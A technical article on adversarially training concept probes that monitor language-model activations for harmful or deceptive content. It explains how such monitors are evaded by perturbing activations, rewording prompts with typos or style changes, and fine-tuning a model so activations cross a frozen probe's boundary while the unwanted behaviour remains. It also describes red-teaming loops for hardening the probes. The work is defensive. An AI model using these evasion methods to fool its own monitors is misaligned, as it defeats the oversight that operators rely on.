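# Adversarial training of concept probes for language model activations

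## What a concept probe is and how it can be fooled

A concept probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to estimate whether a concept, such as harmfulness or dishonesty, is present. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. Developers use them to watch for misuse, to study what a model represents and, more recently, to change how a model behaves. A probe with excellent test results can still fail when somebody disguises a request or when further training changes the model. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which fits the classifier on the worst examples an opponent can produce within stated limits, rather than on ordinary examples alone. The method became established with image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to probes.

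### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model common in probing experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two components. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward component transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. In simplified notation, the step that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives for layer ℓ is

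h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

This running sum is the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. An activation, written h, is the state of the stream at one layer for one token. Because attention draws on earlier tokens, the activation at the final token of a prompt carries information about the whole prompt, and many probes use only that token's activation.

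### From activations to a score

The simplest probe is linear:

z(h) = w·h + b.

Here w is a vector with the same number of entries as h, b is a single number, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A positive score counts as "concept present". The vector w gives a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. The boundary between "present" and "absent" is a flat surface at right angles to w.

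Finding w and b requires labelled examples, and the choice of examples matters a good deal. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a probe for ambition from 11,854 short texts. They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new texts on each, one expressing ambition and one not. A second prompted model checked the labels, and they kept only pairs with opposite labels. The pairing is meant to stop sentence structure from giving the label away. They then ran each text through the model under study, recorded the activations and adjusted w and b by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the numbers to lower the error. Accuracy on the final token was close to guessing at the embedding layer, before attention has mixed in any context, and far higher at every later layer.

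A probe might learn the concept by itself instead of finding it in the model. To test for this, Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained on scrambled labels and scrambled inputs, where accuracy should collapse. They also cut the probe to fewer than 80 parameters, and its accuracy was still good. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, pointed out that fitting them with the standard loss is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

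A probe with hidden units transforms the activation before taking the weighted sum. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the form z(h) = w·φ(h) + b with φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where E is a matrix, e is a vector, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Setting φ(h) = h gives the linear probe again. The hidden units let the boundary bend, so the probe can detect a concept even when no flat surface separates its activations from the rest. However, the probe no longer has a single direction in activation space, and the fit depends on the random starting point. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found enough variation between starting points to recommend training many copies and keeping the best.

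A threshold turns a probe's score into a decision. The false positive rate is the share of examples without the concept that score above the threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of examples with the concept that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. AUROC, or AUC, summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A deployed monitor, however, runs at one threshold, usually a strict one, because even a 1% false positive rate would raise 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million harmless prompts daily. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform badly at that threshold.

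### Detecting, explaining, editing

Detection is the most established use of probes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed.

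Probes used for explanation are meant to show where and when a model represents something. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In a 50-layer image classifier, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Abdelwahab and colleagues applied an ambition probe to a story word by word, and its output rose above 0.5 where the text implied ambition and fell again afterwards. Alain and Bengio required that the probe never influence the model it measures.

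That condition no longer holds when a developer uses the probe to edit the model. The developer runs the model, scores its activations with the probe, and computes how to change each of the model's weights to move the scores in the desired direction. Training applies those changes and repeats the process. *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) edits models this way, with a probe called a discriminator.

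Most such edits use low-rank adapters, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced to reduce the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning. The original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 together. B starts at zero, so the edit begins from exactly the original model. Even with so few trainable numbers, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models. An adapter can therefore change a model's behaviour, or change only what a probe measures.

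### Three ways to fool a probe

The score of a text x is z(h_θ(x) + δ), where θ denotes the model's weights and δ denotes anything added directly to the activation. An opponent can change δ, x or θ.

**Changing the activation.** Suppose a harmful request produces an activation with a score of 0.8. Someone with access to the model's internals could add a small vector pointing against w and lower the score to −0.2 without changing the prompt. Few attackers have that access, but the case is still worth studying because rewording a prompt affects the probe only by changing h. A probe that withstood all activation changes up to a given size would also withstand every rewording that changes the activation by no more than that.

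**Changing the input text.** A user can make a probe miss a request by rephrasing, misspelling or restyling it, even unintentionally. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) added ordinary typing errors, about three characters per message, to the input of a probe that detects malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a 1% false positive rate, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A single typo rotates the activation at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees, and the effect fades to under 15% of that within about ten tokens, so typos near the token the probe reads do the most damage. Changes in style can do more damage than typos. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a deception probe on a 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.544 on pirate-style text, where 0.5 is guessing, while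 a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.862. The paper attributes this to the larger model following the style instruction so thoroughly that it overwrites the features the probe relied on. If that is right, probes will not become more robust by default as models become more capable.

**Changing the model's weights.** Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to lower its harmfulness score while the probe is frozen (its own weights stay fixed). An easy way to lower the score is to shift the activations of harmful answers across the probe's boundary and have later layers compensate, so that the answers stay the same. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that with frozen probes, the activations cross the boundary but the unwanted behaviour remains. Gradient descent on an objective defined by the probe can produce this result without an attacker.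 A change in the weights can alter the activations of every text the model processes, whereas a rewording disguises one request at a time. It also has no obvious size limit like the one that can be set for δ.

### Why accurate probes are fragile

Ordinary fitting rewards a probe for using anything that predicts the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) makes this precise for classifiers in general. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function that turns an input x into a number. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if y·f(x + δ) is still positive on average when an opponent chooses the worst permitted change δ for each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, meaning that it helps predict the label on unaltered inputs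 but small changes to those inputs can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a target class at random, altered the image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. A new classifier trained only on this set still reached 63.3% accuracy on normal test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they chose the target class by a fixed rule instead, so that the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. The invisible patterns were therefore real regularities in the data, and a classifier that relies on them is doing what it was trained to do.

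Probes plausibly behave the same way, since a linear probe with thousands of weights can add up many faint correlations. Zhang and colleagues say their discriminators may fit non-robust features and then become unreliable guides for fine-tuning, and they give this as a reason for training probe and model against each other. The image results do not cover every case, however. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of learned weights rather than any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had left open the possibility of such bugs, which cleaner training data would not necessarily remove.

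A probe can also rely on a feature that is hard to alter but is still the wrong one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests and found that they flagged between 29% and 42% of prompts that only sound harmful. The probes had partly learned to detect alarming language, which accompanies harm in most datasets but isn't itself harm. David and colleagues found a related problem on prompts without added typos. When they held out one whole dataset from training and tested on it, their probes' AUC dropped from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92. Much of the original score had depended on the test prompts coming from the same sources as the training prompts.

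### The min-max objective and the aims of hardening

Adversarial training replaces the average error with the average worst-case error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formulation that most later work follows. For a probe on activations it becomes

min over w, b of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( z(h + δ), y ) ].

L is a loss that grows as the score disagrees with the label y, E is the average over the training examples, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the opponent may make. In the inner step, the opponent looks for the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on each example. In the outer step, the developer chooses w and b to minimize the average loss under these attacks. The inner step has an exact formula for the linear probe but requires a search for other probes. The formula can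 also cover attacks through text if the opponent chooses among permitted rewordings of x instead of choosing δ, and fine-tuning if the opponent chooses among changes to θ.

If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted change fools the probe on those examples. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the permitted set, and if the search misses the worst change, the measured loss will be lower than the true worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary inputs, since a boundary that stays far enough from every example can be more complicated than one that only separates them. A linear probe's boundary is always flat, which may limit how robust adversarial training can make it.

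People harden probes for different purposes. An operator wants a detector that still works when users try to evade it. Someone editing a model needs a probe score that improves only if the model behaves better. A researcher who wants an explanation needs a direction that represents the concept it is named after. This property is called faithfulness, and it has to be measured separately.

These aims can conflict. Worst-case training makes a probe rely less on useful but non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues show that this can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, though they also construct a case where a classifier loses no accuracy. A robust probe may also fail to detect the intended concept. It might withstand every small change to the activation and still detect only alarming vocabulary. The conflict is sharpest between editing and detection. Zhang and colleagues consider an edit successful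 when the activations of malicious prompts nearly overlap with those of normal ones, at which point the discriminator can barely tell them apart. An operator could then no longer rely on the same probe for monitoring.

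## Training a linear probe against worst-case changes to activations

The exact formula for the opponent's best change makes it possible to work out by hand which features a hardened linear probe will keep.

### The formula for the worst change

Let the label y be +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The margin of an example is m = y(w·h + b). The probe is right when the margin is positive, and a larger positive margin means its score is further from the decision threshold of zero. Adding δ to the activation changes the margin to m + y(w·δ), so the opponent chooses the permitted δ that minimizes y(w·δ).

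The answer uses the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, which is the largest value w·u can reach when u has size at most 1. With a budget of ε the opponent can reach ε times as much, in either direction, so the worst-case margin is

m − ε‖w‖*.

The dual norm depends on which norm limits the size of δ. If ε limits the Euclidean length of δ, the worst δ is parallel to w, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w, ‖w‖₂. If ε limits each entry of δ separately (the max norm), the worst δ shifts every entry by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. For w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the worst δ lowers the margin by 0.5 under the Euclidean limit and by 0.7 under the max-norm limit.

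*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the max-norm case to explain why linear classifiers are fragile in high dimensions. The worst-case change lowers the margin by ε times the number of entries times the average absolute weight, so the drop grows with the number of entries even though no entry moves by more than ε. With 4,096 entries, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the margin falls by about 4.1. The paper tests a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the error to 99%.

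### Why this differs from weight decay

The usual loss for a linear probe is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), which falls as the margin rises. The change that most reduces the margin therefore also does the most damage to the loss, and the min-max objective becomes an ordinary minimization:

min over w, b of E [ log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖* − y(w·h + b))) ].

As in ordinary fitting, the problem is convex. (Goodfellow and colleagues printed a version that multiplies the penalty by y, which would reward large weights for one of the two classes. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, pointed out the slip.)

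The term ε‖w‖* resembles weight decay, which adds a multiple of the size of the weights to the average loss. Weight decay is added outside the loss, so it pushes the weights down equally hard regardless of the examples. Because the adversarial penalty is inside the loss, each example contributes its own push, equal to ε multiplied by 1/(1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖*)). This push fades for examples that the probe already classifies correctly by a wide margin. If ε‖w‖* is 1, an example on the boundary (m = 0) pushes at 73% of the full strength ε, while an example with m = 6 pushes at 0.7%.

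Goodfellow and colleagues considered this an advantage. They successfully trained a neural network on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied weight decay to the first layer, a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training data.

Galloway and colleagues objected that the penalty fades only when ε is small. For a Euclidean budget, the worst-case margin equals ‖w‖₂(y·d − ε), where d is the signed distance from the example to the boundary. Adversarial training therefore moves every example a distance ε towards the wrong side, while weight decay only changes how steeply the loss rises. If ε is larger than most examples' distance from any reasonable boundary, the moved examples stay on the wrong side and the penalty never disappears. When Galloway and colleagues retrained the 3-versus-7 classifier with ε = 0.25, the penalty stayed active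 for much of the training. With ε = 0.5, training failed altogether. Anyone hardening a probe should therefore choose ε by comparing it with the distances of ordinary examples from the boundary. Activations have no natural unit comparable to pixel brightness, so a value of ε taken from another model or layer is of little use.

### Which features a hardened probe keeps

To see the effect on the weights, suppose an activation has 101 independent features, each with variance 1 within each class. One strong feature has mean 2y, and 100 weak features each have mean 0.2y. The two classes are equally common. Let μ be the mean vector for the positive class, so the negative class has mean −μ.

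The score of a positive example is then normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the accuracy under attack is

Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / ‖w‖₂ ).

Without an attack, the best weights equal the means, which are 2 for the strong feature and 0.2 for each of the 100 weak ones. This gives w·μ = 2 × 2 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 and ‖w‖₂ = √8 ≈ 2.83, so the accuracy is Φ(8/√8) ≈ Φ(2.83), or 99.8%. The weak features contribute half of w·μ.

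Suppose the opponent can shift each feature by up to 0.2. The weights sum to 2 + 100 × 0.2 = 22, so the worst-case shift reduces the margin by 0.2 × 22 = 4.4. Accuracy is then Φ(3.6/2.83) = Φ(1.27), or 89.8%. A probe that uses only the strong feature is less accurate without the shift, at Φ(2) = 97.7%, but its accuracy falls only to Φ(1.8) = 96.4% with it.

The same formula gives the other values in this table. The middle row shows the best probe for a budget of 0.1, which has weights of 1.9 and 0.1.

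| Probe | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights equal to the means | 99.8% | 98.0% | 89.8% | 38.9% |
| Weights of 1.9 and 0.1 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 68.6% |
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 97.1% | 96.4% | 94.5% |

The weights in the lower two rows follow from a theorem for two equally common Gaussian classes. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates it in simplified form from earlier work. The opponent can do no better than move the class means towards each other, and the best defence is the classifier that would be optimal for the moved means if there were no attack. Under a max-norm budget with independent features of equal variance, each mean moves towards zero by ε, stopping if it reaches zero. A budget of 0.1 leaves means of 1.9 and 0.1, while a budget of 0.2 leaves 1.8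 and zero, so the weak features get no weight. The theorem covers every classifier, so no probe, linear or not, could beat 96.4% at ε = 0.2 in this example.

The example is a variant of one that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues use in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Their strong feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Their weak features have a small mean η, and the opponent may shift each feature by 2η, which is enough to make the weak features look as if they came from the wrong class. They prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data or computation went into it. An ordinarily trained linear classifier scores above 99% without an attack and below 1% with one. An adversarially trained one scores 95% in both cases.

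The paper reports a similar pattern for linear classifiers on real images of digits. The robust classifier gave no weight to features whose correlation with the label was below a threshold, and ordinary training on only the well-correlated features produced a robust classifier without adversarial training. The paper also reports that adversarial training of image networks can improve ordinary accuracy when training examples are few and reduces it when they are plentiful. Probe training sets are often small compared with the thousands of weights in a probe, so adversarial training may reduce a probe's ordinary accuracy less than the theorem suggests, but this is a guess from image data.

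Training on random changes is not a substitute for training on worst-case ones. In the worked example, random shifts of plus or minus 0.2 largely cancel out in the weighted sum. They add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.57 to the score, compared with a worst-case drop of 4.4, and accuracy stays at 99.7%. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network with random shifts of 0.25 per pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, hardly better than the 89.4% for an ordinary network.

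### The choice of norm decides the result

Suppose the opponent in the same example has a Euclidean budget instead. Rescaling a probe so that ‖w‖₂ = 1 doesn't change its decisions, and its accuracy under attack is then Φ(w·μ − ε). The penalty ε is the same for every direction, so the best direction without an attack remains the best under attack. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove more generally that with balanced classes of this kind, a Euclidean budget creates no conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy. If one class is rarer, the conflict returns, because the attack moves the best boundary to favour the common class. This matters for monitoring, where harmful requests are rare, although an operator might instead set the boundary's position from a target false positive rate.

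The ranking of the two probes can reverse if the limit on the opponent is Euclidean distance instead of the max norm. Shifting all 101 features by 0.2 moves the activation a Euclidean distance of 0.2 × √101 ≈ 2.01. If the opponent can move the activation that far in any direction, the probe that uses every feature scores Φ(2.83 − 2.01), or about 79%. The probe that uses only the strong feature, which did better under the max norm, scores Φ(2 − 2.01), or just under 50%, because the opponent can apply the whole shift to that one feature.

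Galloway and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. They trained a digit classifier against small shifts to all pixels, and its accuracy fell to chance when they completely changed a small number of pixels. A classifier with ordinary training withstood that attack but not the small shifts, and one trained with weight decay withstood both reasonably well.

Real activations don't have independent features of equal variance. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within each class and how they vary together. Without an attack, the best direction is Σ⁻¹μ, which gives extra weight to features that vary little. The effect of a Euclidean budget follows from the theorem in Dan and colleagues, although they do not carry out this derivation themselves:

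1. By the theorem, the best direction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the vector of length at most ε that minimizes (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z).
2. If ε is smaller than ‖μ‖₂, the best z uses the whole budget. At that point the gradient must be parallel to z, so Σ⁻¹(μ − z) = z/λ for some positive number λ.
3. The left side is w, so z = λw. Substituting this back gives Σw = μ − λw, and therefore w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix.
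4. The condition that z has length ε becomes λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε, which fixes λ.

When ε = 0, λ is zero and w is the ordinary optimum. As ε approaches ‖μ‖₂, half the distance between the two class means, λ grows without limit and λI dominates Σ. The direction of w therefore approaches that of μ, which points along the difference between the class means.

An example with two features shows why this helps. Let the means be 1 and 0.2 and the variances 1 and 0.01. The ordinary optimum weights the features 1 to 20, because the second varies so little, and reaches 98.7% accuracy. A worst-case change of Euclidean length 0.5 reduces that to 1.2%. The difference-of-means probe weights the features 1 to 0.2. Its accuracy is only 85.1% without an attack but 70.2% under the same attack, close to the 70.6% of the best possible probe for changes of that size. The loss in ordinary accuracy is large here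 because the second feature provides most of the usable signal.

Galloway and colleagues tried nearly the same thing on the 3-versus-7 task by setting the weights to the average 3 minus the average 7. The error under attack fell from 99% to about 60%, while the ordinary error rose from 1.6% to about 5.2%. Their attack used the max norm, so the result doesn't test the formula directly. They also report that training with weight decay converges to approximately the same weights. This is expected because least-squares fitting with a squared weight penalty also produces directions of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. For Euclidean budgets and roughly Gaussian activations, a developer may get much of the benefit of adversarial training by using weight decay or by subtracting one class average from the other.

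Preprocessing also affects the result. Some probe pipelines first rescale and rotate the activations so that Σ becomes the identity matrix. A Euclidean budget applied after that step does not change the best direction, so adversarial training could produce the same probe as ordinary training.

### Searching for the worst change when the probe has hidden units

With hidden units, the score is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the entries of h, and the dual-norm formula no longer applies. The standard replacement is projected gradient descent, the search that Mądry and colleagues used in their 2017 work on image classifiers. For each activation in a training batch, it works as follows:

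1. Choose a random starting change δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Take a small step of size α. Under the max norm, add α times the sign of each entry of g. Under the Euclidean norm, add α·g/‖g‖₂.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it back. Under the max norm, cut every entry to the range from −ε to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, shrink δ to length ε.
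5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the probe's weights to lower the loss on h + δ.

The developer has to repeat the search at every update because the worst change depends on the current weights. With a ten-step search, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. This adds a lot of computation for image classifiers but little for a probe, since the developer can record the activations once and run the search through the probe alone. A probe with 512 hidden units on activations of 4,096 entries has about 2.1 million weights, compared with 8 billion in a model such as Llama-3-8B.

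A single step with α = ε takes even less computation. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. For a linear probe under the max norm, it finds the exact worst change. For other classifiers it's an approximation, but training on examples it produced reduced their digit network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. After this training, the network's average confidence on the adversarial images it got wrong was still 81.4%.

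Galloway and colleagues recommend checking that the search is strong enough by raising the budget until accuracy falls to chance or below. If accuracy never falls that far, the search has probably failed. They also report evidence that single-step training can make a network produce misleading gradients instead of making it robust.

When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers instead of the input, they also found that networks with unbounded hidden units made their activations very large, so that a change of fixed size no longer mattered. This cannot happen when a probe is trained on recorded activations, because the language model is not being trained. It can happen when a developer trains the model at the same time as the probe.

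### Earlier work on concept vectors and concept models

Researchers tried related ideas on image classifiers before probes of language models became common. They started from the concept activation vector, the weight vector of a linear probe trained to separate the activations of images that show a concept, such as fins, from activations of random inputs. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) found that these vectors depended heavily on the random inputs. They tested the vectors by using them to retrieve pictures of sharks or cats from 20 image categories, and repeated each test with 50 random seeds.

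The method changes each input by one gradient-sign step before recording its activations. The step raises the score of the class the network already predicts, which is meant to push the two groups further apart. A worst-case step would push them together, so despite its name, the method isn't adversarial training in the min-max sense. It also averages ten linear models fitted on different random samples.

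On the VGG16 network, the average share of shark pictures retrieved with the fins concept rose from 18.4% to 76.8%. For cats and the tail concept, it rose from 51.9% to 80.6%, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points. The averaging may account for part of these gains, particularly the greater stability. Every published result for the fur concept is identical for VGG16 and AlexNet, which looks like a copying error. Soni and colleagues' only evidence of resistance to attack is that attacked images stay closer to the new concept vector than to the old one. They did not attack the concept vector itself.

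Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) used worst-case training on concept bottleneck models in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. These models first predict a list of concepts from an image, such as wing colour or beak size, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The attacks changed the predicted concepts without changing the predicted class, which made the model's explanation for its answer wrong.

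Their defence uses two nested loops. The inner loop repeatedly alters the image within a max-norm budget to increase the concept error. The outer loop trains the model on a weighted sum of the class error, the concept error and the concept error on altered images. During the first half of training, they adjust only the part of the model that predicts concepts. They tested the defence on handwritten digits, photographs of 200 bird species and knee X-rays. This table gives the share of concepts that an attacker could erase with and without the defence, using the same training schedule.

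| | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| With adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images was clearest for the birds, where the error rose from 11% to 18% for concepts and from 21% to 28% for species. On the digits, the concept error stayed at 3%. The defence also worked less well against attacks that add false concepts. On the birds, the number of concepts added, as a share of those originally present, fell only from 31% to 23%.

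Sinha and colleagues altered pixels and trained the network that computes the concepts. A language model stays fixed while a probe is trained on its activations, so training can only change how the probe uses the features already there. Their results are encouraging for the method but provide little evidence of how robust a probe can be when the representation is fixed.

Direct tests of worst-case training on language model probes, with a stated limit on how much the activation can change, are hard to find. The nearest recent work uses random changes to text. David and colleagues found that typing errors weakened a linear probe that detects malicious prompts, then retrained it on prompts with random combinations of typos, altered capitals and altered final punctuation. At a 1% false positive rate, the retrained probe caught between 93.8% and 98.0% of malicious prompts, depending on the type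 of change. Training on random changes suits accidental errors and needs no change to the deployed system, but it gives no guarantee against an opponent who searches for the most damaging typo.

### What a ball around an activation leaves out

The method's main limitation is that no prompt can produce most of the changes it defends against. It treats every point in a ball around each activation as a possible attack, where the budget ε sets the size of the ball. An attacker who can only type prompts can reach only the activations that the language model computes from those prompts.

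Defending against activations that no text can produce can lower accuracy unnecessarily. In the example with 101 features, a budget of 0.2 per feature made a hardened probe that uses only the strong feature the best choice, with 97.7% accuracy without an attack. If no rewording can shift more than ten of the weak features at once, the ordinary probe's margin shrinks by only 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4. It still scores 99.6% under the worst rewording, about two percentage points more than the hardened probe scores without an attack.

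The ball also omits changes that text can easily produce. David and colleagues measured a rotation of 43 to 56 degrees at a typo, which moves the activation by 73% to 94% of its length if the length stays the same. A ball large enough to contain that movement might well include activations in which the concept itself has changed, and a probe should not give the same answer for those.

Hardening a probe within a small ball can make it worse against a large change outside the ball. Suppose a rewording lowers the strong feature by 3 and leaves the weak ones unchanged. The ordinary probe loses 6 of its 8 points of margin but still catches 76% of positive examples, while the probe that relies only on the strong feature catches 16%. An opponent who searches among actual prompts can find such changes because the search isn't restricted to the ball.

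## Training a probe on adversarial inputs and near misses

When a developer trains on actual prompts, every example is something a user could type. The dual norm gives the worst change to an activation, but no formula gives the worst rewording of a prompt, so developers have to search for damaging prompts and can train only on the ones they find.

The procedure is a loop:

1. Collect prompts that contain the concept but score below the threshold, and harmless prompts that score above it.
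2. Check that each prompt still deserves its label.
3. Add the checked prompts to the existing training set and refit the probe.
4. Reset the threshold so that a fixed share of ordinary harmless prompts, such as 1%, scores above it.
5. Measure how many attacks the probe catches among types of attack that played no part in the earlier steps, then start again.

### Collecting both kinds of error

A small example shows why training on missed attacks alone isn't enough. Suppose an activation has three features, each 0 or 1, for alarming words, harmful intent and formal wording. The training set contains harmful requests with alarming words, (1, 1, 0), and harmless requests with none of the three features, (0, 0, 0). The linear probe with the widest margin gives alarming words and harmful intent a weight of 1 each and formal wording a weight of 0, with a threshold of 1. A formal harmful request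 without alarming words, (0, 1, 1), scores exactly at the threshold, so the probe can't classify it.

The developer now adds such requests as harmful examples. The widest-margin weights become 1, 2 and 1, with a threshold of 1.5, and both kinds of harmful request score 3. But the probe also flags a harmless formal request with alarming words, (1, 0, 1), which scores 2. Every formal request in the training set was harmful, so the probe gives formal wording a positive weight toward harm. If the developer also adds that near miss, labeled "harmless", the weights become 0, 1 and 0, and the probe relies on intent alone.

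The same applies to any property the collected attacks share. For instance, if all of them come from a fine-tuned model and all the harmless examples come from the original, the probe may learn to detect the fine-tuning instead of the concept.

Kramár and colleagues included near misses when they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts collected and labelled harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The probe they selected for further experiments still flagged 6.7% of the short near misses, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

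### Checking the labels

Prompts where the probe disagrees with the labeller include the labeller's errors as well as the probe's. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and the probe misses five of them. If the labeller wrongly calls 1% of the 9,900 harmless prompts harmful, about 99 prompts that the probe scored correctly will also look like misses. Only about 5% of the apparent misses are real, so a probe refitted on all of them would learn mostly from mislabelled prompts.

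A rewritten prompt that no longer triggers the probe may also no longer be harmful. Kramár and colleagues guarded against this in their adaptive red-teaming set, in which a language model had rewritten known attacks. An automated judge compared the model's answer to each rewritten prompt with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and the answer was at least as harmful as that baseline. This rule excludes harmless rewrites, but also prompts with harmful intent that the model refuses to answer. A developer who wants the probe to recognise intent would need to label those prompts separately.

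An automated search can exploit a flaw in its scoring. When Kramár and colleagues searched for better red-teaming prompts, early runs sometimes favoured prompts that crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing answer as a success. They fixed this by counting missing answers as failures.

### Refitting and resetting the threshold

The refit should use the old examples as well as the new ones, since a probe trained only on recent misses may stop catching the attacks it caught before. Refitting also changes the scores of ordinary prompts. Adding many harmful examples tends to push scores up, so at the old threshold the new probe may catch more attacks only because it flags more prompts of every kind.

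Kramár and colleagues' results show how much the threshold matters. They chose it by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on near misses. When they reduced the weight for missed attacks to 1, the selected probe design's false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the share of adaptive red-teaming attacks it missed rose from 42.5% to 69.6%. Someone comparing rounds of the loop could easily mistake such a change for a gain or loss in robustness. Kramár and colleagues had sometimes used hard cutoffs for false positive rates but found the resulting jumps in the metric confusing. Fixing the false positive rate makes rounds easier to compare, while a weighted average lets an operator state how serious each kind of error is.

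The prompts used to set the threshold should resemble normal traffic and should not come from the training set. If the developer used near misses instead, the threshold would rise until the probe flagged almost none of them, and the probe would miss more attacks. The sample also needs to be large. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the actual false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

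The threshold also needs checking when the model changes. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned successors. On XSTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that share alarming words, the change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, so the probes separated the two kinds of prompt about as well as before. But if every score rises by the same amount, the false positive rate at a fixed threshold can rise even though the AUC stays the same.

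### Testing on attacks left out of training

Because a probe can score well by recognising the style of its training datasets, it should be tested on whole datasets or types of attack that were left out of training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which the AUC of malicious-prompt classifiers fell by 8 to 16 points under this stricter test. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) applies a similar test within a single safety domain, training on six benchmarks and testing on the seventh.

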